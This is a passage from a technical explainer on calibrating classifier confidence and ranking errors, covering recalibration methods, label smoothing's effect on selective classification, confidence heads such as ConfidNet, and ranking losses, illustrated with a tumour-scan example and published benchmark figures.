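Isotonic calibration has a different side effect, which is that it can create ties. Its fitted curve never falls, but it can have flat stretches, and every decision on a flat stretch gets the same confidence. Scorer Q, for example, ranked ten decisions with its two errors in fifth and sixth place from the top. An isotonic curve fitted to those ten decisions gives the first four a confidence of 1 and the other six 0.67. Failure AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because each error now ties with the four correct decisions that used to rank below it. The gain would carry over to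 new cases only if Q's errors are more common in the middle of its ranking than at the bottom, and ten decisions are far too few to tell.

*Histogram binning* gives every decision in a bin the same confidence. Where the original order was good, these ties lose information. Rabanser and Papernot advise against the method because the choice among tied cases becomes effectively random. A hospital can avoid this by sorting cases by their original confidence and using the calibrated number only where it needs a probability.

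With three or more classes, even temperature scaling can change the order, because the confidence then depends on all the logits. Rabanser and Papernot compare an input whose logits are −2, −3 and −3 with one whose logits are 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, but at T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428. The first input's confidence falls further because raising the temperature makes both of its other classes more probable relative to the top class, while the second input's closest class is already almost as probable as the top class and can gain little on it.

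Experiments disagree about whether these swaps help. Galil and colleagues found small improvements. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and found that temperature scaling improved ECE but left excess AURC largely unchanged. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports six comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fitting T on held-out cases lowered failure AUROC in all six, by between 0.002 and 0.018. Even fitting T on the test set itself, which no real user could do, raised failure AUROC by at most 0.0024.

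A developer of a binary system can therefore leave calibration until after training, but not the ordering, which is why classifier B was easy to repair and classifier A was not.

### Which part of a score carries the ordering?

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference with a decomposition that holds for proper scoring rules. It is easiest to follow with the Brier score. As before, *c* is the confidence and *z* is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Let *q* be the true chance that this particular decision is right, and let *m* be the average of *q* over all decisions with the same confidence. Then

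$$\mathbb E[(c-z)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb E[(c-m)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[(m-q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[q(1-q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

The *calibration loss* is the reliability term from the earlier decomposition. The *grouping loss* comes from giving the same confidence to decisions whose true chances differ. The *irreducible loss* would remain even if the network's confidence matched the true chance for every decision.

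Suppose that half of a hospital's scans are easy, with a 98% chance of a right decision, and half are hard, with an 82% chance. Overall accuracy is 90%. Four ways of assigning confidence give these results:

| Confidence on easy / hard scans | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.90 | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0836 | 0.0900 | 0.50 |
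| 0.98 / 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.0836 | 0.0836 | 0.72 |
| 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.1087 | 0 | 0.0836 | 0.1922 | 0.72 |
| 0.82 / 0.98 | 0.0256 | 0 | 0.0836 | 0.1092 | 0.28 |

Classifier A, in the first row, is perfectly calibrated, and its lack of ordering is measured entirely by grouping loss. A strictly increasing map can't reduce that loss, because decisions with equal confidence before the map still have equal confidence afterwards. The second and third rows have the same ordering and differ only in calibration loss, which such a map can remove.

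The fourth row shows that a low grouping loss isn't enough to order errors correctly. The confidence separates easy scans from hard ones perfectly, but the hard scans get the higher confidence. Zhu and colleagues conclude more generally that accurate probabilities require both good calibration and good separation. When calibration is perfect, groups with higher confidence have higher accuracy, so the only remaining ordering problem is among decisions that have the same confidence.

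The grouping loss in the first row is only 7% of the Brier score, but it accounts for the entire difference between no ordering and an AUROC of 0.72. Training on a proper score, including the calibration rewards that some developers now use for language models, penalizes grouping loss, but the penalty may be weak.

### Training methods that improve calibration

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether training methods known for good calibration also help find errors. They trained several image classifiers with each method, used the largest class probability as the confidence, and compared the results with ordinary training. The 2024 paper repeated and extended this work, with three training runs for each combination.

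*Label smoothing* softens the training labels, for example from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05 in a binary task. *Mixup* trains the network on blends of two images with blended labels. *Focal loss* gives less weight to training cases where the network already assigns a high probability to the correct class. The table gives the 2024 results for ResNet110, a 110-layer network, on CIFAR-10. The AUGRC figures follow from the accuracy and failure AUROC by the identity that links the three.

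| Training method | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | AUGRC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.30% | 0.901 | 9.52 | 6.9 |
| Mixup | 94.69% | 0.862 | 16.27 | 8.3 |
| Label smoothing | 93.86% | 0.814 | 25.89 | 12.6 |
| Focal loss | 93.87% | 0.907 | 9.89 | 7.3 |

Mixup raised AURC by 71% even though it made the network more accurate, so it must have worsened the ordering of errors. Label smoothing multiplied AURC by 2.7 but AUGRC by only 1.8. AURC weights confident errors more heavily than AUGRC does, so the difference suggests that much of the harm from label smoothing occurs among the most confident decisions. Focal loss hardly changed the ordering, and its AURC rose slightly because accuracy fell.

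The 2023 paper found nearly the same pattern in its own runs (9.94 for ordinary training, 15.05 for mixup and 24.50 for label smoothing). The effect was smaller on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing raised AURC from 89.05 to 110.60 and mixup lowered it slightly, to 87.39, because accuracy improved. These results come from older networks on small images and vary too much to show that calibration training always harms ordering, but they are enough to show that a developer can't infer good ordering from a good ECE.

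Methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs often worsened the ordering too. The *energy score*, which combines all the logits into one number, lowered failure AUROC from 0.901 to 0.847 on the same network. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in goals. A classifier's errors tend to lie between the known classes, where the largest class probability is low. An unfamiliar input may lie far from all of them and still get a high probability for one class.

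### Why label smoothing disturbs the order

Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to a general drop in confidence. During training with these methods, the average confidence in correct decisions falls, and their confidence scores overlap more with those of errors. A general drop can't be the full explanation, because lowering every score by the same amount would not change the order. Confidence in some correct decisions must fall more than confidence in some errors.

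Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, explain how this happens. They compare the training gradient, which determines how each step changes the network, with and without label smoothing. If α is the strength of the smoothing and K the number of classes, the extra downward push on the winning class's logit is

$$\alpha(1-P_{\text{error}})-\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

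where P_error is the true chance that the decision is wrong. With two classes this is α(½ − P_error). Suppose two decisions have the same confidence at some point in training, but one has a 5% chance of being wrong and the other a 40% chance. With α = 0.1, the push is 0.045 on the safer decision and 0.01 on the riskier one. If the chance of error is 70%, label smoothing even pushes the winning logit up by 0.02. Of two equally confident decisions, the one more likely to be right loses more confidence.

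A network that had learned the smoothed labels perfectly would still rank its decisions correctly, since smoothing moves all the true probabilities towards one half by the same rule. Smoothing harms the ranking when the network fits some cases worse than others. Xia and colleagues tested this by training networks only on photographs and adding sketches to the test set. They accepted the most confident 10% of decisions, about 9,100 cases. Of these, 168 were errors with ordinary training, 470 with smoothing of 0.1, and 905 with smoothing of 0.3, most of them on sketches.

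The effect also appeared on ordinary photographs and in a street-scene task, for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches). When Xia and colleagues capped the error rate at 1% on ImageNet, the networks trained with label smoothing had coverage close to zero.

Their binary tests are less informative. They used bank-marketing records, online-shopping records and film reviews, and label smoothing worsened AURC on all three. But the smoothing strength was 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 on ImageNet, and the effect was weaker on the two sets of records. They also warn that small numbers of errors made those risk-coverage curves imprecise.

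For networks with many classes, Xia and colleagues recommend *logit normalization*, a method from *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. It subtracts the average logit, divides the logits by their overall size, and uses the largest result as the confidence. With this method, networks trained with label smoothing ordered their errors almost as well as ordinary ones. With two classes, however, the method gives every case the same confidence, because subtracting the average leaves two logits of equal size and opposite sign, and dividing by their size removes any difference between cases. A developer who wants good ordering from a binary classifier should probably avoid label smoothing from the start.

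### Flat minima

Zhu and colleagues also looked for a training method that improves both calibration and ordering. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights to make the loss small. At a *flat minimum*, the loss stays small when the weights change a little. They conjectured that a network there has a wider gap between its confidence in right and wrong decisions, because with a narrower gap, small weight changes would flip many correct decisions.

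They combined two existing techniques. *Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) first finds the small change in the weights that would raise the loss most, approximately

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}$$

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and ρ for the size of the change. It then updates the weights with the gradient measured at θ + ε̂. *Stochastic weight averaging* (SWA) averages the weights from several points late in training.

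For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the combination lowered AURC from 9.52 to 5.33 and ECE from 3.83% to 0.45%. Failure AUROC rose from 0.901 to 0.941, while accuracy barely changed (94.30% to 94.36%). SAM alone had a slightly lower AURC than the combination, at 4.93, but a higher ECE, at 2.55%. On CIFAR-100, the combination lowered AURC from 89.05 to 67.08 and ECE from 14.98% to 2.30%, although some of the AURC improvement came from higher accuracy.

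Part of the benefit may come from avoiding a late decline in failure AUROC. Zhu and colleagues noticed that it could fall near the end of ordinary training while test accuracy was still rising. A developer who keeps the most accurate version of a network may therefore discard an earlier one that ranked its errors better.

The experiments establish the improvement more firmly than its cause. Zhu and colleagues support their conjecture with a mathematical bound on the network's expected error, but the bound doesn't directly concern the order of the network's confidences. SAM also doesn't cancel the harm from label smoothing. Xia and colleagues trained all their vision transformers with SAM, and those trained with label smoothing still ranked their errors worse than those without it.

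### When calibration does help

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, replied to Zhu and colleagues that proper calibration can help to find errors in some tasks. They point out that a network may be overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, so that a single temperature can't correct both. Their method measures average confidence minus accuracy separately for each class and uses the result to set a temperature for each:

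$$T_k=T\,(1+\gamma\,\mathrm{MCS}_k)$$

Here MCS_k is the scaled gap for class *k*, which is positive when the model is overconfident, and γ controls how strongly MCS_k changes the common temperature T. For EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier, ordinary temperature scaling lowered ECE from 14.5% to 14.4%, while the class temperatures lowered it to 1.4%.

Adjusting confidence differently for each class can improve the ordering of errors in a binary task, as an earlier example shows. A network made 100 "tumour" and 100 "no tumour" decisions, all with a confidence of 0.8. It got 90 of the "tumour" decisions and 70 of the "no tumour" decisions right, and its failure AUROC was 0.5. Changing the confidences to 0.9 for "tumour" and 0.7 for "no tumour" raises failure AUROC to 0.66. Platt scaling with a slope of 1.10 and an offset of 0.67 makes this change. ECE for the pooled decisions doesn't reflect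 the improvement, because it is zero both before and after.

Ao and colleagues provide only limited evidence for this argument. They compared methods using one network on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, by sending a growing share of uncertain cases to experts and measuring accuracy on the rest. Only ordinary temperature scaling and their own method beat the uncalibrated network, and their method's lead was clearest when experts took between 15% and 40% of cases. Label smoothing started with the highest accuracy but fell behind once experts took 5%, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues' findings. Ao and colleagues also calibrated classifiers for a two-class sentiment task, but they tested error detection on images with many classes.

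*Multicalibration* goes further than calibrating each class separately. It requires confidence to match accuracy within many subgroups of cases, such as scans from each machine or patients in each age group. Rabanser and Papernot describe a result by Gollakota and colleagues that links strong multicalibration to a simple test, which a classifier passes if no second model can predict its errors better than its own confidence does. Classifier A would fail this test if some subgroup contained mostly hard scans. Calibrating each subgroup would then improve the ordering, but a hospital would need enough labelled scans from each one.

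### Measures aimed at overconfidence

ECE also has a weakness at high confidence. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that it counts a gap of 0.05 equally at every confidence level. At a confidence of 0.55, such a gap means that 50% of decisions are wrong instead of the implied 45%. At 0.95 it means 10% instead of 5%, which is twice as many errors as a user would expect. They propose the *calibrated size ratio* (CSR), which sums over the wrong decisions only:

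$$\mathrm{CSR}=\frac1N\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\frac{1}{1-c_i}$$

An error with a confidence of 0.60 adds 2.5 to the sum, and one with 0.99 adds 100. Perfect calibration gives an expected ratio of 1, and overconfidence about errors raises it. Classifier A's 100 errors at 0.90 give exactly 1. If one of them had a confidence of 0.9999 instead, the ratio would rise to about 11, while ECE would stay below 0.002 and failure AUROC would fall only from 0.5 to 0.495. Martin-Maroto and colleagues interpret a ratio of 11 to mean that the errors are what one would expect from a calibrated dataset 11 times as large.

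A single case can therefore dominate the result, and that case may be mislabeled. Martin-Maroto and colleagues use a normal approximation to judge whether a high ratio could be due to chance, but for small samples it underestimates how often chance produces one. In their simulations with perfectly calibrated confidences, 0.7% of 100-case datasets exceeded a limit that only 0.13% should exceed under the approximation.

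CSR doesn't measure ordering, since A gets a perfect value. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore pair it with *confidence-weighted accuracy*, the share of total stated confidence that belongs to correct decisions. This is higher than ordinary accuracy when correct decisions have higher confidence on average than errors, but it also depends on the scale of the confidences. Classifier B orders its errors perfectly but scores 0.902, barely more than A's 0.900, because its confidences of 0.52 and 0.51 are close together. Recalibrating them to 1 and 0 would raise its score to 1 without changing the ordering.

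In tests on 15 real datasets, Martin-Maroto and colleagues found that standard recalibration methods can produce confidences that CSR marks as risky. A hospital that relies on the stated probabilities has reason to check for such confidences after recalibrating. But CSR has no finite value if an error has a confidence of exactly 1, so it is poorly suited to a language model that sometimes writes "100%" after a wrong answer.

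## How is a network trained to report its own confidence?

Recalibration adjusts the confidence that a classifier already has. A developer can instead add a confidence head and train it to tell right decisions from wrong ones. The label on a scan gives the diagnosis but not how confident the network should have been, and the main designs differ in what they use in place of that missing label.

### The hint method

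*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) compares its method to an exam in which a student can ask for hints for a small penalty in marks. A sensible student asks only on questions they are unsure about, so an examiner could infer the student's confidence from where they asked for hints.

Their network has two branches that share the same *features*, the numbers computed by its second-to-last layer. One branch outputs the class probabilities *p*, and the other outputs a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. During training, the program mixes the network's probabilities with the correct answer *y*, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

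$$p'=c\,p+(1-c)\,y$$

It then computes the loss from the mixture:

$$L=-\ln p'_{\text{true}}-\lambda\ln c$$

The first term is the usual log loss for the true class. The second is a penalty for the hint, weighted by λ. A confidence of 1 means no hint and no penalty, while a confidence near 0 reveals almost the whole answer and incurs a high penalty. After training, the network gets no hints. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains that the decision then comes from *p* alone, and *c* serves as the confidence score.

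Suppose a patient has a tumour, but the network gives "tumour" a probability of only 0.2 and decides "no tumour". On a second scan its decision is right, and it gives the true class 0.9. With λ = 0.5, the losses at four levels of confidence are:

| Confidence c | Error: mixed probability | Error: log loss | Error: charge | Error: total | Right decision: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.11 |
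| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.16 |

The error has its lowest total at a confidence of about 0.42, and the right decision has its lowest total with no hint at all. More generally, let *t* be the probability that the network gives to the true class. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best confidence for a single case:

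$$c^*=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-t)}\right)$$

The best confidence rises with *t* and reaches 1 when *t* is 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.67 in this example. The confidence branch isn't given the true class, so it can learn only the confidence that works best on average for cases with similar features.

The formula may explain why DeVries and Taylor had trouble with a fixed λ. As training continues, *t* rises on the training cases until nearly all of them are above 1/(1 + λ), and the confidence drifts to 1 for every input. To prevent this, they set a *budget*, β, for the average of −ln c. After each update of the network's weights, the program raises λ if this average is above β, to increase the penalty for hints, and lowers λ if the average is below β.

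A fixed budget forces the network to report low confidence on some decisions even when it makes few errors. DeVries and Taylor set β, the target for the average confidence loss, to 0.3 in their main tests. If 10% of the training decisions are errors and all the others have a confidence of 1, a confidence of about 0.05 on each error brings the average loss to 0.3. If only 1% are errors, even a confidence of 0.001 on each uses less than a quarter of the budget, so some correct decisions will get low confidence too.

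Hints also weaken the gradient that corrects mistakes. In the example, with a confidence of 0.42, the gradient that pushes the tumour probability up is only 13% as large as it would be without a hint. DeVries and Taylor found that a network could come to rely on hints and fail to learn complicated boundaries between classes. They therefore give hints on only half of the cases in each training batch, so the classifier still receives the full gradient from errors in the other half.

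Their main tests measured how well *c* separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. For three networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.94 with the largest class probability and between 0.95 and 0.97 with the learned confidence. The networks' accuracy hardly changed. But methods that are good at spotting unfamiliar inputs can be poor at ordering errors, so these results don't settle whether hints improve the ordering.

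In a safety-assurance guide for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) cite more direct evidence from a comparison on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Learned confidence and an ensemble of networks gave the best trade-offs between accepting correct decisions and accepting errors, but they needed different thresholds, roughly 0.7 and 0.9 respectively.

Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that *c* in the hint method is not a probability of being right, because its scale depends on the budget and the charge. By the formula, if λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the best confidence for the error in the example falls from 0.42 to 0.11, although the network's decision is the same. A hospital therefore can't compare confidence values from two such networks, and it must retest its threshold whenever the developer retrains the model.

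### ConfidNet and the true-class probability

In the hint method, the best confidence for each case depends on *t*. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) train a head, a small network called ConfidNet, to predict *t* itself, which they call the *true-class probability*.

In a binary task, this target, *t*, perfectly separates right decisions from wrong ones, except when the two class probabilities are tied. Let *u* be the class-probability confidence, the larger of the two class probabilities. If the decision is right, the true class has the larger probability, so *t* = *u*. If the decision is wrong, *t* = 1 − *u*. Because *u* is above 0.5 unless there is a tie, *t* is above 0.5 for right decisions and below 0.5 for wrong ones. For the missed tumour in the example, *u* is 0.8 but *t* is 0.2.

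With K classes, the decision is still right if *t* is above 1/2, and it is wrong if *t* is below 1/K. Between the two it could be either. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first class is the true one. The decision is right, and *t* is 0.40. If the network gives 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03 in another case, and the second class is the true one, the decision is wrong, yet *t* is higher, at 0.42. With 100 classes, the ambiguous range runs from 0.01 to 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between the values of *t* for right and wrong decisions.

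Nobody knows the true class of a new case, so ConfidNet has to estimate *t* from the network's features. The developer first trains the classifier as usual, then freezes it so that its decisions can't change. ConfidNet passes the classifier's features through five more layers and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average squared difference between this output and *t*. In a second stage, the developer copies the layers that produce the features and fine-tunes the copy to predict confidence, while the original still makes the decisions.

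*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples from photographs of house numbers. When the classifier misread a digit with a class probability of 0.60, ConfidNet lowered the confidence to 0.45. When the classifier read a digit correctly with a class probability of 0.82, ConfidNet raised the confidence to 0.89.

ConfidNet was compared with the largest class probability over five training runs. One measure was *AUPR*, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors. If a hospital flags the model's least confident decisions, precision is the share of flagged decisions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors that are flagged. A higher AUPR is better, and random flagging gives an AUPR roughly equal to the error rate. Each cell below gives the result for the largest class probability first and ConfidNet second.

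| Dataset | Failure AUROC | AUPR | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, simple network) | 0.973 / 0.979 | 0.473 / 0.597 | 0.83 / 0.70 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.929 / 0.932 | 0.462 / 0.486 | 5.58 / 5.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.912 / 0.921 | 0.484 / 0.537 | 12.66 / 11.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.859 / 0.872 | 0.713 / 0.736 | 113.2 / 108.5 |

ConfidNet was better on every measure, but its gains in failure AUROC were small. The larger gains in AUPR suggest that it helped most among the least confident decisions, which matter to a hospital that can review only a few cases. On CIFAR-100, its AURC was worse than that of *Monte Carlo dropout* (101.4), which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off.

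The second training stage roughly doubles the computation, so a fair baseline is two ordinary classifiers whose probabilities are averaged. In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Corbière (2022) reported a CIFAR-10 AUPR of 0.540 for ConfidNet and 0.488 for the pair, although their failure AUROCs were almost equal (0.924 and 0.923).

Corbière also shows misread house numbers on which ConfidNet's confidence was too high. The classifier read a blurred 3 as a 9 with a probability of 0.93, and ConfidNet still gave that prediction a confidence of 0.74. All of these datasets have at least ten classes, so they don't test the binary case, where the target is cleanest.

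### Right-or-wrong targets

A more obvious target is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The head then becomes a second binary classifier, and developers usually train it with *binary cross-entropy*:

$$-z\ln c-(1-z)\ln(1-c)$$

where *z* is 1 if the main decision was right. This is the log loss, a proper scoring rule, so with enough data and a flexible enough head, the output approaches the true chance of being right.

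Corbière and colleagues tested this alternative in the same head. They also tried focal loss and a ranking loss that compares right and wrong decisions within each training batch. The AUROC figures come from Corbière's later thesis.

| Training of the head | SVHN, AUPR | CIFAR-10, AUPR | CIFAR-10, failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on *t* | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.921 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.919 |
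| Focal loss | 0.500 | 0.478 | 0.919 |
| Batch-wise ranking loss | 0.481 | 0.440 | 0.915 |

Regression scored highest each time, but its lead over cross-entropy on SVHN was 0.007, smaller than the variation of about 0.011 in ConfidNet's AUPR across the five runs of the main experiment. The ranking loss scored lowest, but the comparison covers only one version of it, applied to a separate head.

Corbière and colleagues suggest that *t* works better than a right-or-wrong label because it carries more detail. The label gives every right decision a target of 1, whether *t* is 0.55 or 0.99. Regression on *t* gives those decisions different targets, so the head can learn something about difficulty from the many right decisions as well as the few wrong ones.

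This advantage must come from limited data, because with unlimited data the right-or-wrong target would order decisions better. If a binary decision has a true chance *q* of being right, its average true-class probability is

$$q\,u+(1-q)(1-u)$$

and squared-error regression approaches this average. It depends on the class-probability confidence *u* as well as on *q*. Consider two groups of scans that a head can tell apart, one where the classifier is overconfident and one where it is underconfident:

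| Group | Class-probability confidence | True chance of being right | Ideal right-or-wrong head | Ideal true-class-probability head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Underconfident | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The right-or-wrong head correctly sends the riskier first group to the radiologist. The head trained on *t* and the class probability both send the safer second group instead. A target can therefore separate right from wrong decisions perfectly for individual training cases and still produce a poor ranking once the head averages it over similar cases.

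The average also isn't a calibrated probability. If *u* and *q* are both 0.9, the average is 0.82. Corbière found that ConfidNet lowered ECE on CIFAR-100 from 22.4% to 15.6%, but temperature scaling lowered it to 5.2%.

### The shortage of errors

Any head needs examples of errors to learn from, but a modern network may classify almost all of its training cases correctly. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a head that outputs 0.99 for every case has an average cross-entropy of only 0.056. This head is well calibrated on the training set but, like classifier A, does not rank the cases at all.

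Regression on *t* has the same problem. When the classifier is correct, *t* is the probability it assigns to the predicted class. If the classifier makes no errors on the training set, ConfidNet's targets equal the classifier's own confidences, and the head can only learn to reproduce them.

*Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* (2021) reports that the imbalance led heads trained on ImageNet with cross-entropy, focal loss or ConfidNet's loss to overfit to the right decisions. The head trained with ConfidNet's loss classed all of the classifier's errors, about 16% of its decisions, as trustworthy. This result doesn't show how well the head ranked errors below right decisions, because every error could pass a fixed threshold and still have lower confidence than most right decisions. The paper proposes a loss with two steep, crossing slopes that push right and wrong decisions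 towards opposite ends of the confidence scale.

An alternative is to train the head on held-out cases, where the classifier makes errors at a more realistic rate. Corbière and colleagues held out 10% of the training data for this, and the results depended on how many errors the held-out set contained. On MNIST, AUPR for the simple network fell from 0.597 to 0.382. The held-out set had 6,000 digits, and with accuracy above 97%, the classifier misclassified fewer than 180 of them. On CIFAR-10, AUPR fell only slightly, from 0.537 to 0.530.

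On CIFAR-100, AUPR rose slightly, from 0.736 to 0.738. The classifier was right on 95.6% of its 45,000 training images, which left about 2,000 errors, and on 66.0% of the 5,000 held-out images, which left about 1,700. A larger held-out set would supply more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier, which could then make more mistakes.

*Reweighting* keeps the same cases and makes each error count for more. *ViLU* (2025), a method for models that match images with text, trains its right-or-wrong head with a weighted cross-entropy. If each error counts *w* times as much as a right decision, the ideal output changes from *q* to

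$$\frac{q}{q+w(1-q)}$$

This still rises with *q*, so in principle the weighting doesn't change how decisions are ranked, but it does change their confidence values. With w = 9, a decision with a 90% chance of being right gets a confidence of 0.5, so the hospital would have to recalibrate the output before using it as a probability. Reweighting also doesn't add new examples of errors, so a head can still memorize the few it has.

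Developers can also create failures by making the training cases harder. DeVries and Taylor crop and flip their images and mask random patches so that the network still misclassifies some training cases. When there were no errors to learn from, their confidence branch began to give low values to easy images, as expected, because the budget requires low confidence somewhere. Corbière and colleagues propose similar methods for ConfidNet as future work. However, a network may fail on a masked image for reasons that have little to do with its failures on real ones. Another approach is to record how often the network got each case right during training, which gives different targets even to cases that it eventually learned.

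### A test on Indian classical music

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCP_α*, tested a new target and a new way of handling the imbalance. Their main classifier identifies which of 12 ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, a 30-second excerpt belongs to. It makes about one error for every eight right decisions. The new target is always 1 for a right decision, and for a wrong one it is

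$$\frac{t}{u+t+\alpha}$$

where α controls the margin between the two. With two classes, *u* and *t* add up to 1, so the target for an error is t/(1 + α). The setting that Singh and colleagues chose, α = 1/K, would keep it below 1/3. An ideal head trained on this target would give 0.71 to the overconfident scans in the earlier example and 0.93 to the underconfident ones, which is the correct order.

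An earlier variant of ConfidNet's target, the ratio t/u, also assigns every correct decision a target of 1. But in a binary task, an error with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 gets a target of 0.96, almost the same as a correct decision. The new target assigns that error at most 0.49, even with α set to zero.

To deal with the imbalance, Singh and colleagues put 20 errors into every training batch of 64 and reused the errors as often as necessary. They also gave different weights to errors from different classes. The results for raga identification were:

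| Confidence score | Failure AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.836 | 0.506 |
| Right-or-wrong head, cross-entropy | 0.768 | 0.259 |
| Right-or-wrong head, focal loss | 0.785 | 0.243 |
| Regression on *t* | 0.851 | 0.254 |
| Regression on the margin target | 0.913 | 0.743 |
| Regression on *t*, balanced training | 0.974 | 0.831 |
| Regression on the margin target, balanced training | 0.995 | 0.960 |

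Balancing the batches mattered more than the choice between the two regression targets. It raised the failure AUROC of regression on *t* by 0.12, twice as much as switching to the margin target did without balancing. Singh and colleagues don't specify whether the right-or-wrong heads also had balanced batches. If those heads didn't, they should be compared with unbalanced regression, which still did better.

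The failure AUROC of 0.995 at the chosen α is probably partly due to luck, since six other values gave between 0.967 and 0.980 with no clear trend. Balanced regression on *t*, at 0.974, is within that range. The margin target has a clearer lead in AUPR, where even its worst setting reached 0.875. Oddly, duplicating errors in the training set reduced the margin head's AUROC to 0.817, even though balanced batches also repeat errors, so the benefit seems to depend on details of the training.

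A second task is to recognize seven kinds of vocal ornament from moment to moment. The classifier makes about one error for every two right decisions, which should help the right-or-wrong target. The right-or-wrong head had a failure AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.923 for regression on *t* and 0.771 for the class probability. This fits the view that regression on *t* helps mainly when errors are scarce. The margin target was again the best, at 0.958. As with ConfidNet, neither task is binary, so the results are only indirect evidence for a tumour classifier.

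Singh and colleagues also tested their best raga confidence head on a different collection of recordings without retraining it. Its failure AUROC fell to 0.626, below the 0.806 of the plain class probability, but rose to 0.982 after they fine-tuned the head on 5% of the new collection's labelled training excerpts. A hospital that buys a classifier with a confidence head may likewise need to label some of its own scans and retrain the head before its confidence scores are useful.

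## How does a ranking loss lower confidence on wrong predictions?

Each confidence head described so far learns a separate target for every case. A *ranking loss* instead compares two cases and adds a penalty when their confidences are in the wrong order or too close together, without needing a target for either case. But late in training, a network makes few errors on its training cases, so the more successful ranking losses mostly lower its confidence in correct decisions that were hard to learn.

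### The simplest penalty

Take one right decision with confidence c_r and one wrong decision with confidence c_w. The penalty for the pair is

$$L=\max\bigl(0,\ m-(c_r-c_w)\bigr)$$

where *m*, the *margin*, is the smallest gap that costs nothing. With m = 0.2, a right decision at 0.8 and a wrong one at 0.9 give a loss of 0.3. If the two confidences swap places, the order is correct but the gap is only 0.1, so a loss of 0.1 remains. At 0.9 and 0.6 the loss is zero.

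As long as the loss is above zero, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_r}=-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_w}=+1$$

Training moves each confidence against its gradient, so it raises c_r and lowers c_w at the same rate until the gap between them reaches *m*. After that, the pair has no further effect on training.

The share of right-wrong pairs in the wrong order is one minus the failure AUROC, with ties counted as half. A developer can't train on that share directly, because a tiny change in one confidence usually leaves every pair in the same order and so gives no gradient. The average penalty over all right-wrong pairs, divided by *m*, does have a gradient and is never smaller than the misordered share. If training lowers this scaled average to 0.05, failure AUROC on the training cases must be at least 0.95.

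Only the gap between the two confidences affects the loss, so a pair at 0.9 and 0.7 has the same loss as a pair at 0.4 and 0.2. The two gradients are equal and opposite, so the loss does not push the pair's average up or down.

The gap between two confidences is not a reliable guide to the difference in the true chances either. In an earlier example, a network had a 98% chance of being right on easy scans and 82% on hard ones. Among pairs of one easy and one hard scan, the easy decision is right and the hard one wrong in 17.6% of cases, and these pairs push the two confidences apart. The reverse is true in 1.6% of cases, and these pairs push the confidences together. The first kind is more common, so the gap widens until it reaches *m*, where those pairs no longer add to the penalty. The average penalty is therefore lowest at a gap of exactly *m*. With m = 0.5, that gap is 0.5, although the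 true chances differ by only 0.16.

For this reason, developers usually add the ranking penalty to a Brier or cross-entropy term. Both are proper scores, so they pull each confidence towards the true chance of being right. If the ranking penalty has too much weight, it widens the gaps between confidences and harms calibration, though developers can correct much of that harm after training.

### Correctness Ranking Loss

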